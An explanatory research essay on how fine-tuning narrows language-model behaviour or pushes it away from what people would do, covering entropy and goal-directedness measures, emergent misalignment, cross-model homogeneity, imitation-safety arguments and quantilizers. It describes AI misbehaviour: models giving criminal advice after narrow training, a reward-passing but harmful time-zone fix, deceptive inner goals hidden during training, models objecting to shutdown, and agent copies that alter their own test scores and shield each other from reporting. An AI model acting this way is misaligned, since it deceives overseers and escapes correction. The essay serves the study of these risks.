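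Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret these results as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one. The results show that low entropy depends on context and is not just a general loss of variety. They are weaker evidence that the model is trying to achieve anything, because a habit of describing pizza would also fix the subject in advance. Predictable text also makes later text more predictable. When the researchers sampled from the base model at a low temperature, its entropy fell as the text went on, even without fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, the difference between a model's own text and other models' text appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. The experiments used simple prompts and did not test agents on long tasks.

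Entropy can even fall when there is no goal to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small Qwen model with random rewards, so no behaviour earned more than any other on average. The model's entropy still changed, depending on a setting called clipping. Within one update, clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 60% can gain 12 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. This upper limit lowers entropy, and a corresponding limit on how far a probability can fall raises it.

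### The mouse and the cheese

A test for purpose has to check whether behaviour changes when the way to reach the goal changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define such a test. A mouse stands in a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and sees where the cheese is before it moves. The researchers predict its moves by assuming that it wants the cheese, with the probability of each move proportional to exp(β·U). Here U is the value of the result, +1 with the cheese and −1 without, and β is how reliably the mouse pursues it. They choose the β that predicts best and compare the result with random guessing:

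MEG = (average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction) − log(1/number of possible moves).

MacDermott and colleagues calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and for one that always does. The same formula gives the other two rows below.

| Mouse | Entropy of its moves once it sees the cheese (nats) | How often it gets the cheese | MEG (nats) |
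|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.50 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Has four paths and picks at random between the two that lead to the cheese | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |

Entropy can't measure purpose. The mouse that always goes left is as predictable as the one that always goes towards the cheese, but assuming that the first mouse wants cheese doesn't help to predict where it goes. The mouse with four paths is unpredictable and still gets the cheese every time. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not whether the mouse achieves it, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MEG also requires a researcher to suggest a goal, or a set of possible goals, to test.

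*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which acts to maximise something. Each description assigns a probability to the observed moves. If the two start at even odds and the agent description makes the moves 1,000 times as likely, the probability that the system is an agent is 99.9%. One of the paper's example devices goes straight ahead until it faces a wall and then turns left, so it is completely predictable even though it has no destination.

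The two descriptions can also fit the same system. AlphaGo's policy network turns a position into a move without looking ahead, so it is a device in the literal sense. But a full description of its rule would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Orseau and colleagues' test shows which description is more useful to an observer, not what is happening inside the system.

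By these standards, text-davinci-002's preference for 97 looks like a habit, since nobody has suggested what saying 97 would achieve. Its answers about bugs are somewhat better evidence of purpose, because they often returned to the same ending after Janus changed the wording. But that can happen without a purpose, just as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A harder test would be to block the usual ending and check whether the model finds another way to leave the question open.

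A purposeful model may also fail through lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. In a task of building towers from blocks, a model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still get the top score for goal-directedness if it does as well as its measurements allow.

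### A smaller cast of characters

Another explanation for narrowing doesn't require the model to acquire a new purpose. A base model can imitate many characters with different goals, and fine-tuning may only change how often each one appears. In symbols,

π(x) = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ(x),

where cᵢ(x) is the probability that character i produces output x, and wᵢ is that character's weight. On this reading, fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves the characters alone. If raters prefer patient, polite answers, the patient and polite characters gain weight. The model's answers then become more alike, and it seems more purposeful because a few characters with similar goals have replaced a crowd.

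On this reading, however fine-tuning weights the characters, the model can't produce an output more often than the character most likely to produce it. If no character sets off the fire alarm more than once in 1,000 late reports, the model can't either. But if one character in 100,000 always sets it off, fine-tuning could give that character all the weight. A model that only imitates characters can therefore still leave the human distribution by always imitating one that is very rare or exists only in fiction.

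Marks and colleagues defend a looser version, in which fine-tuning also refines the chosen character, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, whose outputs then also expressed a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but writing it unasked suggests a character who secretly sabotages programs rather than one who follows instructions.

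Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike any real or fictional character would count against their view. They attribute some strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to limited ability. An author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This explanation is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any oddity unless they decide in advance what counts as a mistake. Inability to spell doesn't explain "thoghtwise", a word in the template that the over-optimised summariser kept using, because models with less training against the same kind of reward wrote normal summaries.

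Marks and colleagues judge the idea that fine-tuning merely updates a prediction about who is speaking to be somewhat too strong, and another of their experiments counts against its strictest form. In a message written from the user's side, the user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the model. In one version, heads means a question about dice and tails means a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such prompts, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about half the time. Predicting what users write would not explain this preference. One explanation is that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in other voices.

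A goal could also belong to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users talking. It might learn to switch between characters according to which one holds the user's attention, even if none of them has that aim. Each reply would sound like a person, and only the pattern of switching would reveal the goal. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *the persona selection model* raises another possibility, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing character.

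Researchers can test these readings by changing the conditions. If a model keeps giving its usual answer when that answer no longer achieves anything, it probably has a habit. If it drops the answer and gets the same result another way, a goal is the better explanation. The strict mixture reading fails if the model comes to do something often that no character would do often. The looser version becomes less plausible if that behaviour is also too useful to be a mistake, or if the model switches between characters to serve a single aim.

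### Six measurements

No single measurement separates narrowing from departure, but several together can.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of final answers, grouped by plan | Loss of variety that word-level entropy can hide | Whether people would produce the answers; it also falls when a model stops making varied mistakes |
| Surprisal under the base model | Wording or steps that the base model did not expect | Odd plans made of ordinary steps, and acts that the base model expects more often than people do them |
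| Many samples from the base model | Whether the plan was already within practical reach | Whether people would produce it |
| Plans from a panel of people | Whether the model uses a plan much more often than people do | Plans too rare to appear in a panel of that size |
| Expert judgement of whether a person would have tried it | Strange plans that no panel is large enough to rule out | Narrowing, if the expert sees one plan at a time |
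| Asking the model for several different plans | Whether the alternatives are still available | Whether the usual plan is human; a failed request doesn't prove that the alternatives have gone |

### Midnight in Kathmandu

Suppose two programs at a company both start at midnight and write to the same file, which sometimes damages it. A coding agent has to fix this and earns a reward if a test finds no damage. The company also asks 60 programmers how they would fix it. Of these, 24 would lock the file so that one program waits for the other, 18 would change one program's start time, 12 would use two files and 6 would merge the programs.

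Suppose three agents each attempt the job 200 times. The narrowed agent locks the file 196 times and changes the start time four times. The departed agent sets one program's time zone to Kathmandu in 50 attempts, so its midnight comes at a different hour, and otherwise chooses among the four ordinary plans in the same proportions as the programmers. The third agent, which is both narrow and unhuman, uses Kathmandu 196 times and locks the file four times. All three pass the test. In 10,000 attempts, the base model locks the file 3,500 times and uses Kathmandu twice.

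| Measurement | Narrowed agent | Departed agent | Agent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of plans (programmers: 1.28 nats) | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.10 |
| Surprisal per token under the base model | ordinary | barely raised in a quarter of attempts | barely raised in nearly all |
| Base model's use of the plan in question | locking: 3,500 in 10,000 | Kathmandu: 2 in 10,000 | Kathmandu: 2 in 10,000 |
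| Programmers with that plan | 24 of 60 | none of 60 | none of 60 |
| Would a colleague have tried it? | yes | no, for a quarter of attempts | no, for nearly all |
| Request for four different plans | the ordinary plans return | varied already, perhaps with Kathmandu among them | ordinary plans return, or further odd ones appear |

Entropy identifies the two narrow agents but doesn't distinguish between them. Average surprisal per token hardly helps, because programmers often set time zones and only the choice of Kathmandu is unusual. That choice has a surprisal of 8.5 nats under the base model, compared with 1.0 for locking the file. Over 500 tokens, the 7.5-nat difference raises the average by only 0.015 nats per token.

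The base model's two attempts with Kathmandu suggest that training made an existing behaviour common. Evidence about programmers has to come from the panel, which is small. Since none of the 60 chose Kathmandu, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such programmers would, which is well below the departed agent's 25%. Showing a much lower limit would take far more programmers, so experts can help where the panel is too small. They should read the agents' and programmers' plans mixed together and without labels, so that knowing a plan came from an AI doesn't affect their answers.

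If the third agent lists the four ordinary plans when asked, training has not erased them. If it instead suggests Kathmandu, Lima, Tonga and a false date, its answers have regained some variety but are no closer to what people would say.

To find out whether the agents are pursuing a result, the company could change the task so that their usual plans stop working. It could make both programs ignore time zones, or use a storage system on which locks have no effect. An agent that tries its usual plan, sees the damaged file and tries something else is responding to the result. One that keeps setting the clock to Kathmandu or locking the file is acting out of habit.

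## How the dangers differ

Each coding agent in the last example stopped the two programs from damaging the file, but the agents would worry the company for different reasons. An agent that nearly always locks the file does what many programmers would do, so they can easily check its work. But if locking fails in some unusual situation, it will fail everywhere the company uses the agent. An agent that sets a clock to Kathmandu time produces a fix that fails in ways its reviewers have never seen.

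### One mistake in every copy

Suppose 5% of doctors overlook a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and 1,000 patients take both. If every patient has a different doctor and the doctors make mistakes independently, about 50 patients will get bad advice, and almost never more than 75. Now suppose all 1,000 patients ask the same model, which either always catches the interaction or, with a 5% chance, always overlooks it. The average is still 50 patients, but now there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice.

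A second opinion also becomes less useful. Two independent doctors would both overlook the interaction only 0.25% of the time, while asking the same model twice leaves the risk at 5%. One advantage of uniformity is that developers who find the mistake can correct it in every copy at once. But an attacker who finds a message that works on one copy can use it on all of them.

Patients could ask a different model instead, but this helps only if the two models have different blind spots. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied how similar different models' answers are. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests, which have many possible good answers, from real conversations with chatbots. For their main experiment, they chose 100 requests and had 25 models each answer every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. They converted each answer into a list of numbers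 representing its meaning and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

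Someone who asks five models for ideas may therefore get the same idea from all of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's outputs, but companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check. The requests were mostly creative, so the results don't show how often different models make the same medical mistake.

### Time is a river

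The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a guide to the scale. Two answers about phone cases will be more alike than one about phone cases and one about oxygen, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, proposed a stricter comparison. Using answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, they measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. The median was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.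 Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but pairs overall still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two regions, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers they examined and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. On this evidence, the models mostly give the same metaphor, with many rare alternatives. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so metaphors about other topics would probably be more varied.

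Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a hundred people asked for a metaphor for time might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid participants but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The study of analogies described earlier compared models with people and found the models more uniform, but it tested a different task.

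The failed trial also suggests a longer-term problem. If people adopt the answers that the models give most often, the human distribution h will move towards the fine-tuned policy π. The models' answers will then look more human even though they are no more varied, and researchers will find it harder to measure what people used to say.

### Thirteen against twelve

Narrowing can also remove minority views even when every rater is honest and the reward model is accurate. Suppose 13 of 25 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 12 prefer B. A reward model that learns these odds exactly will score A higher by log(13/12), or about 0.08. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty gives A 83% of the time with a β of 0.05, and 99.97% of the time with a β of 0.01.

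This matters little if A and B are advertisements for phone cases, but more if someone has asked how to mourn a parent and B describes a minority's custom.

Real reward models are less accurate than the one in this example. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores correlated less with people's average ratings for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters. Some of this drop is expected, because any imperfect score will correlate less well with ratings that barely differ. But if a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training still teaches the policy to favour that answer.

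### A mechanic's advice on robbing banks

Fine-tuning can also make a model favour harmful things that people do. In "emergent misalignment", training a model on one kind of bad answer, such as the insecure code described earlier, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) credits the discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues.

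Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included familiar crimes such as robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers also produced the effect. Because a numerical reward carries little information about how a villain behaves, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something the model had already learned.

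To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was especially active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They therefore explain the effect much as Marks and colleagues do, as a change in the character the model plays.

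Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these characters. They found similar features in four open models, then searched a million web pages for text that activated them. The search returned stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a good deal of sarcasm. The models' pretraining data is not public, so the researchers used a public collection instead and could not show that the models had learned anything from these pages.

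They then tested whether such text causes the effect. The figures below are for one model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, trained at the same learning rate each time.

| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Web pages selected by the search, lightly edited | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Questions and answers that a model wrote from those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

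Fine-tuning on human writing about villains did not reliably make the model behave like a villain. Questions and answers based on the same writing had a clearer effect, and those based on randomly chosen pages had a weaker one, at 4.0%. The content therefore contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the way models write, and the experiment could not separate these two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of assistant.

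Other results are also evidence against a single switch from good to evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful answers in one experiment depended on how far a question was from the training examples. This relationship was different when researchers instead prompted a model to play an evil character.

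Emergent misalignment is a narrowing relative to the base model, because the fine-tuned model produces fewer characters. Relative to an assistant that never changes character, it adds variety. An assistant that answers as a villain 35% of the time and as itself the other 65% has an entropy over characters of 0.65 nats, while one that never changes has zero. In either case, the harmful answers are of familiar human kinds. Readers will easily recognize that a suggestion to rob a bank is wrong, but subtly bad medical advice is just as human and much harder to notice.

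### Why people avoid Kathmandu

A programmer reviewing a file lock knows to check what happens if the program crashes while holding the lock, and whether two programs can end up waiting for each other forever. Locks have failed in these ways before, but nobody has a similar list of checks for a program that runs as if it were in Kathmandu.

Suppose the company is in London and the program also records sales. Kathmandu is five and three-quarter hours ahead in winter, so the program will date a sale made at 8 p.m. on 31 January as 1 February, and the company's January accounts will be wrong. The test won't show this because it checks only whether the file is damaged, and the reviewer may not think of the accounts.

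As long as people were doing the work, the person who wrote the reward did not need to foresee the false time zone. A programmer would have avoided it without being told, perhaps from a vague sense that other parts of the system rely on the clock. Many human habits have unwritten reasons like this one. Reward training can discard these habits, because an agent that gets the same reward whether or not the accounts are accurate has no reason to keep them accurate.

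This is why a rare plan deserves extra checking even when it passes every test. Rarity is only a warning, though, since people also avoid good ideas out of habit, as Go players did before move 37. If a company forbids the time zone trick, a reward-seeking agent may find another trick that the company hasn't forbidden.

Companies also use their experience with people to decide how closely to supervise them. A manager who has worked with many accountants knows roughly which mistakes they make and how often, and can check for them. An agent that makes fewer mistakes on average may still be harder to supervise if it makes different kinds of mistakes.

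### The case for imitation

A system that only imitates people should have less of this problem. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this idea to the most extreme danger, that an AI system takes control of the world and causes or allows human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had that control. Doing both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not produce.

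Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments against this conclusion. Most of these suppose that some part of the imitator develops its own goals and takes over. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction may require a part that decides what to think about. Its goal would be to predict accurately, and controlling the world's resources would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have seen its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to. An account in which its influence ends when the prediction is finished explains everything it has observed, and is simpler than one in which it can act on the outside world. The part would therefore have no reason to consider taking over.

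Yudkowsky also argues that a system that can simulate people making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a plan inside the calculation does nothing until something carries it out. The imitator can work out how a person would order computer parts without sending any emails. It also only needs to simulate human planning, which stops well short of using every available resource.

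Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more deceptive possibility in 2019. Part of a network might have its own goal, imitate people perfectly during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue that goal after release. Cohen and Hutter object that this part would need to believe that its world continues after each adjustment to the network, and nothing in its task would teach it that. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation another part produces. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should gradually replace it with something simpler or more useful. They say this is not a knockdown argument, and they are less sure of it than of their other replies because it depends on how the network is built.

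David Krueger objected in 2019 that "reach the goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "reach the goal as a person would", and that learning systems tend to learn simple rules. The reply is that the simpler rule doesn't fit the training data. People who want to finish a paper spend hours on its wording, but none of them has first seized control of the world to prevent interruptions. Even so, a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on their plans, and it could be dangerous in between.

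The remaining two arguments are stranger. In the first, from a story by Gwern Branwen, a model might infer that it is in a story about an AI that conquers the world and continue the text accordingly. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to conquer the world, so the text they would write doesn't contain a working plan. In the second, from Paul Christiano, a predictor that considers many explanations for its data might give significant weight to the possibility that distant intelligent beings are producing it and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation without the beings would account for the same data more simply.

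### What the argument leaves out

The conclusion concerns extinction and has little bearing on smaller harms. An author who can't conquer the world can still describe an ordinary burglary or computer break-in, and a model with access to tools might carry one out while continuing the story. It's also unclear what a faithful imitation of a person would do if it could run as a million copies at once, because nobody has observed a person in that position.

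The argument also applies only to systems that imitate people. Much of the reasoning text that developers now use for fine-tuning comes from other models, and a system trained on it imitates those models, which may have learned their behaviour from reward.

Michael Cohen also worked on the study of the silent teacher, which found that an imitator cannot rule out acts that people would never take. The two positions are compatible because a pure imitator takes each act only as often as it predicts a person would. If an imitator gives a disastrous act a probability of one in a trillion and makes a million decisions a day, it would take the act about once in 2,700 years. That small error is nearly harmless in the imitator, but a policy that earns reward for the act could take it every time, with a KL divergence from the imitator of only 27.6 nats per decision.

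### Copying people or searching for results

Cohen and Hutter therefore regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods very differently from imitators. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible and no longer aim to make them human-like. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict these agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

A model that only imitates has no reason to choose an action that the people it learned from would not choose, but a model trained on human ratings may find a harmful and inventive way to get high ratings. This is a more modest claim than saying that RLHF makes a model likely to deceive its developers during training. Some RLHF models object to being shut down when asked about it. People sometimes cite this as evidence for the stronger claim, but it reveals little about hidden plans because most people and most fictional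 robots would object too.

A broader argument starts from the fact that an AI system wouldn't found a successful company or invent a new branch of science by accident. It could copy people who knew what to do, or it could search for actions that produce a desired result. Such a search is ruthless by default, because effects on other people count only if they change the result. If developers penalise a model for lying, for example, they can in practice penalise only the lies they detect, so the model may learn to avoid getting caught.

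On this view, today's language models mostly behave decently because they got most of their abilities from imitating people. The studies of pass@k give this some support, since reinforcement learning often made models more reliable at what they could already do. The danger would come with systems that have to go far beyond what people already know, such as millions of models sealed in a box for a thousand years and expected to come out with new sciences. They would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. If they keep the ideas that work, every round of learning replaces a little of what they learned from people. With 1% replaced each round, less than 1% would remain after 500 rounds.

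One objection is that people also learn from results, and humanity invented all its sciences without new text from outside, yet most people aren't ruthless. Defenders of the argument reply that social instincts make people care about others for their own sake, and that nobody knows how to write a reward that would do the same for an AI system.

More optimistic researchers think developers could keep training a model for good character alongside its other training. They also point out that overseers can watch everything an AI system does, which no employer can do with a person, so cheating might rarely be worthwhile. Others reply that character training works now because it draws on what models learned from human text about how an honest person behaves, and that connection could weaken as the models change. A separate judge that never changes would keep the standards constant, but a capable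 enough model might learn to fool it. Nobody has built a system that learns in this open-ended way, so neither view has been tested directly.

The task also limits ruthlessness. A chess program evaluates only moves on the board, so it would never give up a pawn to save a life, but it would never bribe the referee either. An agent that can send emails and spend money has many more ways to get what its reward measures.

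### Reasoning that people can't follow

Reviewers who don't recognise a plan can sometimes read the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues read the written reasoning of versions of o3-mini that they had rewarded for bad answers. One described taking on a "bad boy" persona, and others mentioned characters that users invent to get around a chatbot's rules. Anyone who read this reasoning would have had a warning before seeing the final answer.

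Reasoning is useful in this way only if people can follow it, and rewarding the final answer does nothing to keep it readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers have defined readability inconsistently. Some ask an AI judge whether a person could follow the text, while others have people check. A strong AI judge may understand reasoning that a person or a weaker model would not. The text can also skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in, even if each sentence makes sense on its own.

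Unreadable reasoning makes both kinds of danger harder to detect, but it doesn't prove that the plan is unhuman. A mathematician's private notes may be impossible for anyone else to follow even if the finished proof is ordinary. Reasoning can also be readable and still harmful, as when a plan to steal money is written in clear English.

### Human does not mean safe

A model can be dangerous without leaving the human distribution h. If one employee in 1,000 steals when given the chance, a model that reproduces h exactly will steal at the same rate. Its KL divergence from h is zero, but a company that gives it a million chances should expect about 1,000 thefts. In this case developers want the model to be narrower than h, because the behaviour they want to remove is part of h.

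Leaving the human distribution is not always dangerous. A mathematical proof may contain a step that no mathematician would have tried, but a program can check every step, and the proof affects nothing until somebody uses it. AlphaGo's move 37 could at worst have lost a game. The false time zone was more dangerous because it changed things that the test did not check. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether people would have taken an action, what it can affect, and how much of that someone can check in advance.

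Cheating on a test is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It showed no misalignment on their main set of questions, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. People also cheat on tests and lie about it, but a particular method of cheating may have no human precedent, and a teacher who knows all the usual methods could miss it.

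The classification is even harder when many copies act together. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are taking a test on connected computers, and one discovers how to change its own score. It leaves a note in a shared folder, and the others read it and do the same. People also cheat and pass notes. But if 1,000 people shared this secret and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be about one in 23,000. Hardly any group of 1,000 people could carry out a plan that depends on all of them keeping quiet, but copies that have all learned never to report one another could easily do so.

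In this example, narrowing in the individual agents lets the group leave the human distribution. Someone who reads one agent's records will see a familiar kind of cheating, and will see how unusual it is only by reading the whole group's records. Many ordinary safeguards are vulnerable to the same problem. A company that requires two employees to approve every large payment relies on the second to object if the first is dishonest, but a second copy of the same agent may approve whatever the first did.

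## Why a remedy for one may not touch the other

Developers who want more variety from a coding agent that always locks the file have to raise the policy's entropy. If an agent sets clocks to Kathmandu time, they have to lower the probability of plans that people almost never choose. Many remedies do only one of these, and some that help with one problem make the other worse.

### Paying for variety

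An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. The best policy is then

π\*(x) = exp(r(x)/τ) / Z.

This formula contains neither the base model p nor the human distribution h, so two outputs with the same reward become equally likely, even if people rarely produce one of them. If all five plans for the late report earned the same reward, the best policy would choose each 20% of the time, including setting off the fire alarm. Policy M, which sets off the alarm a quarter of the time, would earn a larger bonus than the policy that behaves exactly as people do.

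A language model has many more ways to gain entropy, because it chooses among a vast number of tokens at each of several thousand steps. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a bonus coefficient of 0.001 caused no trouble in training a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, but that entropy exploded by step 40 with a coefficient of 0.005. Such an explosion often produces "disordered and incoherent text", according to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), in which case the bonus has restored variety by making the model write things that nobody would write.

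Developers can also raise entropy by loosening the upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of rare tokens grow faster. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that this made entropy surge early in training. But by step 80, the tokens at the model's most uncertain points were mostly formulaic ones such as "so" and "let", and its reasoning followed rigid templates.

Rescaling rewards can have the same side effect as an entropy bonus. In the damaged file example, the Kathmandu plan passes the test, so MARA would train the model toward producing it as often as locking the file. Asking a model for several answers is safer in this respect because it doesn't train the model, but some of the extra answers may also be odd.

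### What a KL budget allows

A KL penalty discourages both narrowing and leaving the human distribution, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Policy N, which always asks a colleague for help, is 2.30 nats from the human distribution and policy M is 2.32, so no practical limit on KL would allow one and forbid the other. A stricter limit of 1 nat would exclude N, which is harmless, but allow a dangerous policy that sets off the alarm nearly 12% of the time and otherwise behaves normally.

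Total variation distance would be a worse choice. Cohen and colleagues prove that if developers limit this distance and then maximise reward, only the actions with the highest expected reward can become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. If the highest-reward action is harmful, training shifts as much probability to it as the limit allows.

### A cap on the ratio

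A cap on π(x)/h(x), the number of times more often the policy does something than people do, separates N from M.

| Policy | KL(π‖h) in nats | Largest ratio π/h | Allowed by a cap of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as people do | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Always works through the night | 0.69 | 2 | yes |
| N: always asks a colleague | 2.30 | 10 | yes |
| M: sets off the alarm 1 time in 4 | 2.32 | 25,000 | no |
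| Like M, but sets off the alarm 1 time in 1,000 | 0.004 | 100 | no |

The last policy would satisfy almost any KL limit, but it breaks the cap because the cap applies to each plan separately rather than to an average over all plans. A cap of 10 also limits KL(π‖h) to log 10, or 2.30 nats, so it is the stricter of the two rules.

The cap does little to prevent narrowing, because it stops a policy from choosing any plan too often but not from dropping a plan altogether. Developers who also want variety could combine the cap with an entropy bonus. If all five plans earned equal rewards, the best policy under both the cap and the bonus would choose each of the four ordinary plans about 25% of the time and the alarm at most once in 10,000.

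### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, turned the cap into a rule for choosing actions. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would do, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. It divides the human probability of each action it keeps by q and drops the rest, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people.

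Suppose a reward ranks setting off the fire alarm first among the five plans and asking a colleague second. A system that maximised this reward would always set off the alarm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 fills its top tenth first with the alarm, which has a human probability of 0.00001, and then with asking a colleague, which supplies the remaining 0.09999. It therefore sets off the alarm once in 10,000 reports and asks a colleague the rest of the time. This is almost exactly policy N, so the method deliberately narrows the policy to keep it from leaving the human distribution.

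Taylor's main guarantee follows directly from the cap. If c(x) ≥ 0 is any cost that the designers forgot to include, then

Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ h(x) c(x).

If people's ways of doing a job cause £20 of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most £200 on average. The designers don't need to know what the damage is, which is useful when people have unwritten reasons for avoiding a plan. Taylor showed that no strategy with an equally strong limit on damage has higher expected utility.

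Best-of-n sampling similarly caps how much more likely any answer can become. A program that draws ten answers and keeps the best can produce a particular answer only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times the answer's original probability. This needs no further training, but the program has to generate ten answers for every one it uses. Building the cap into the model is harder, and a researcher replying to comments on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

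### Where quantilizers fall short

How well the cap limits harm depends on its reference. If developers use a base model that sets off the alarm 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may set it off 10% of the time. Common harms can also become ten times as common. If one employee in 1,000 steals, the quantilizer may steal once in 100 opportunities, and if 5% of doctors overlook a drug interaction, the quantilizer may miss it half the time.

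A quantilizer also seldom picks rare good plans. With q = 0.1, it would play AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move 37 at most once in 1,000 such positions, even if it ranked the move first. Lowering q allows better plans but raises the limit on hidden harm by the same factor.

The cap protects much less when applied to each step than when applied to a whole plan, because the factors multiply. If each token can be at most twice as likely as under h, a text of 30 tokens can still be about a billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But it assumes a finite set of possible situations, and a coding agent with internet access faces far too many to list.

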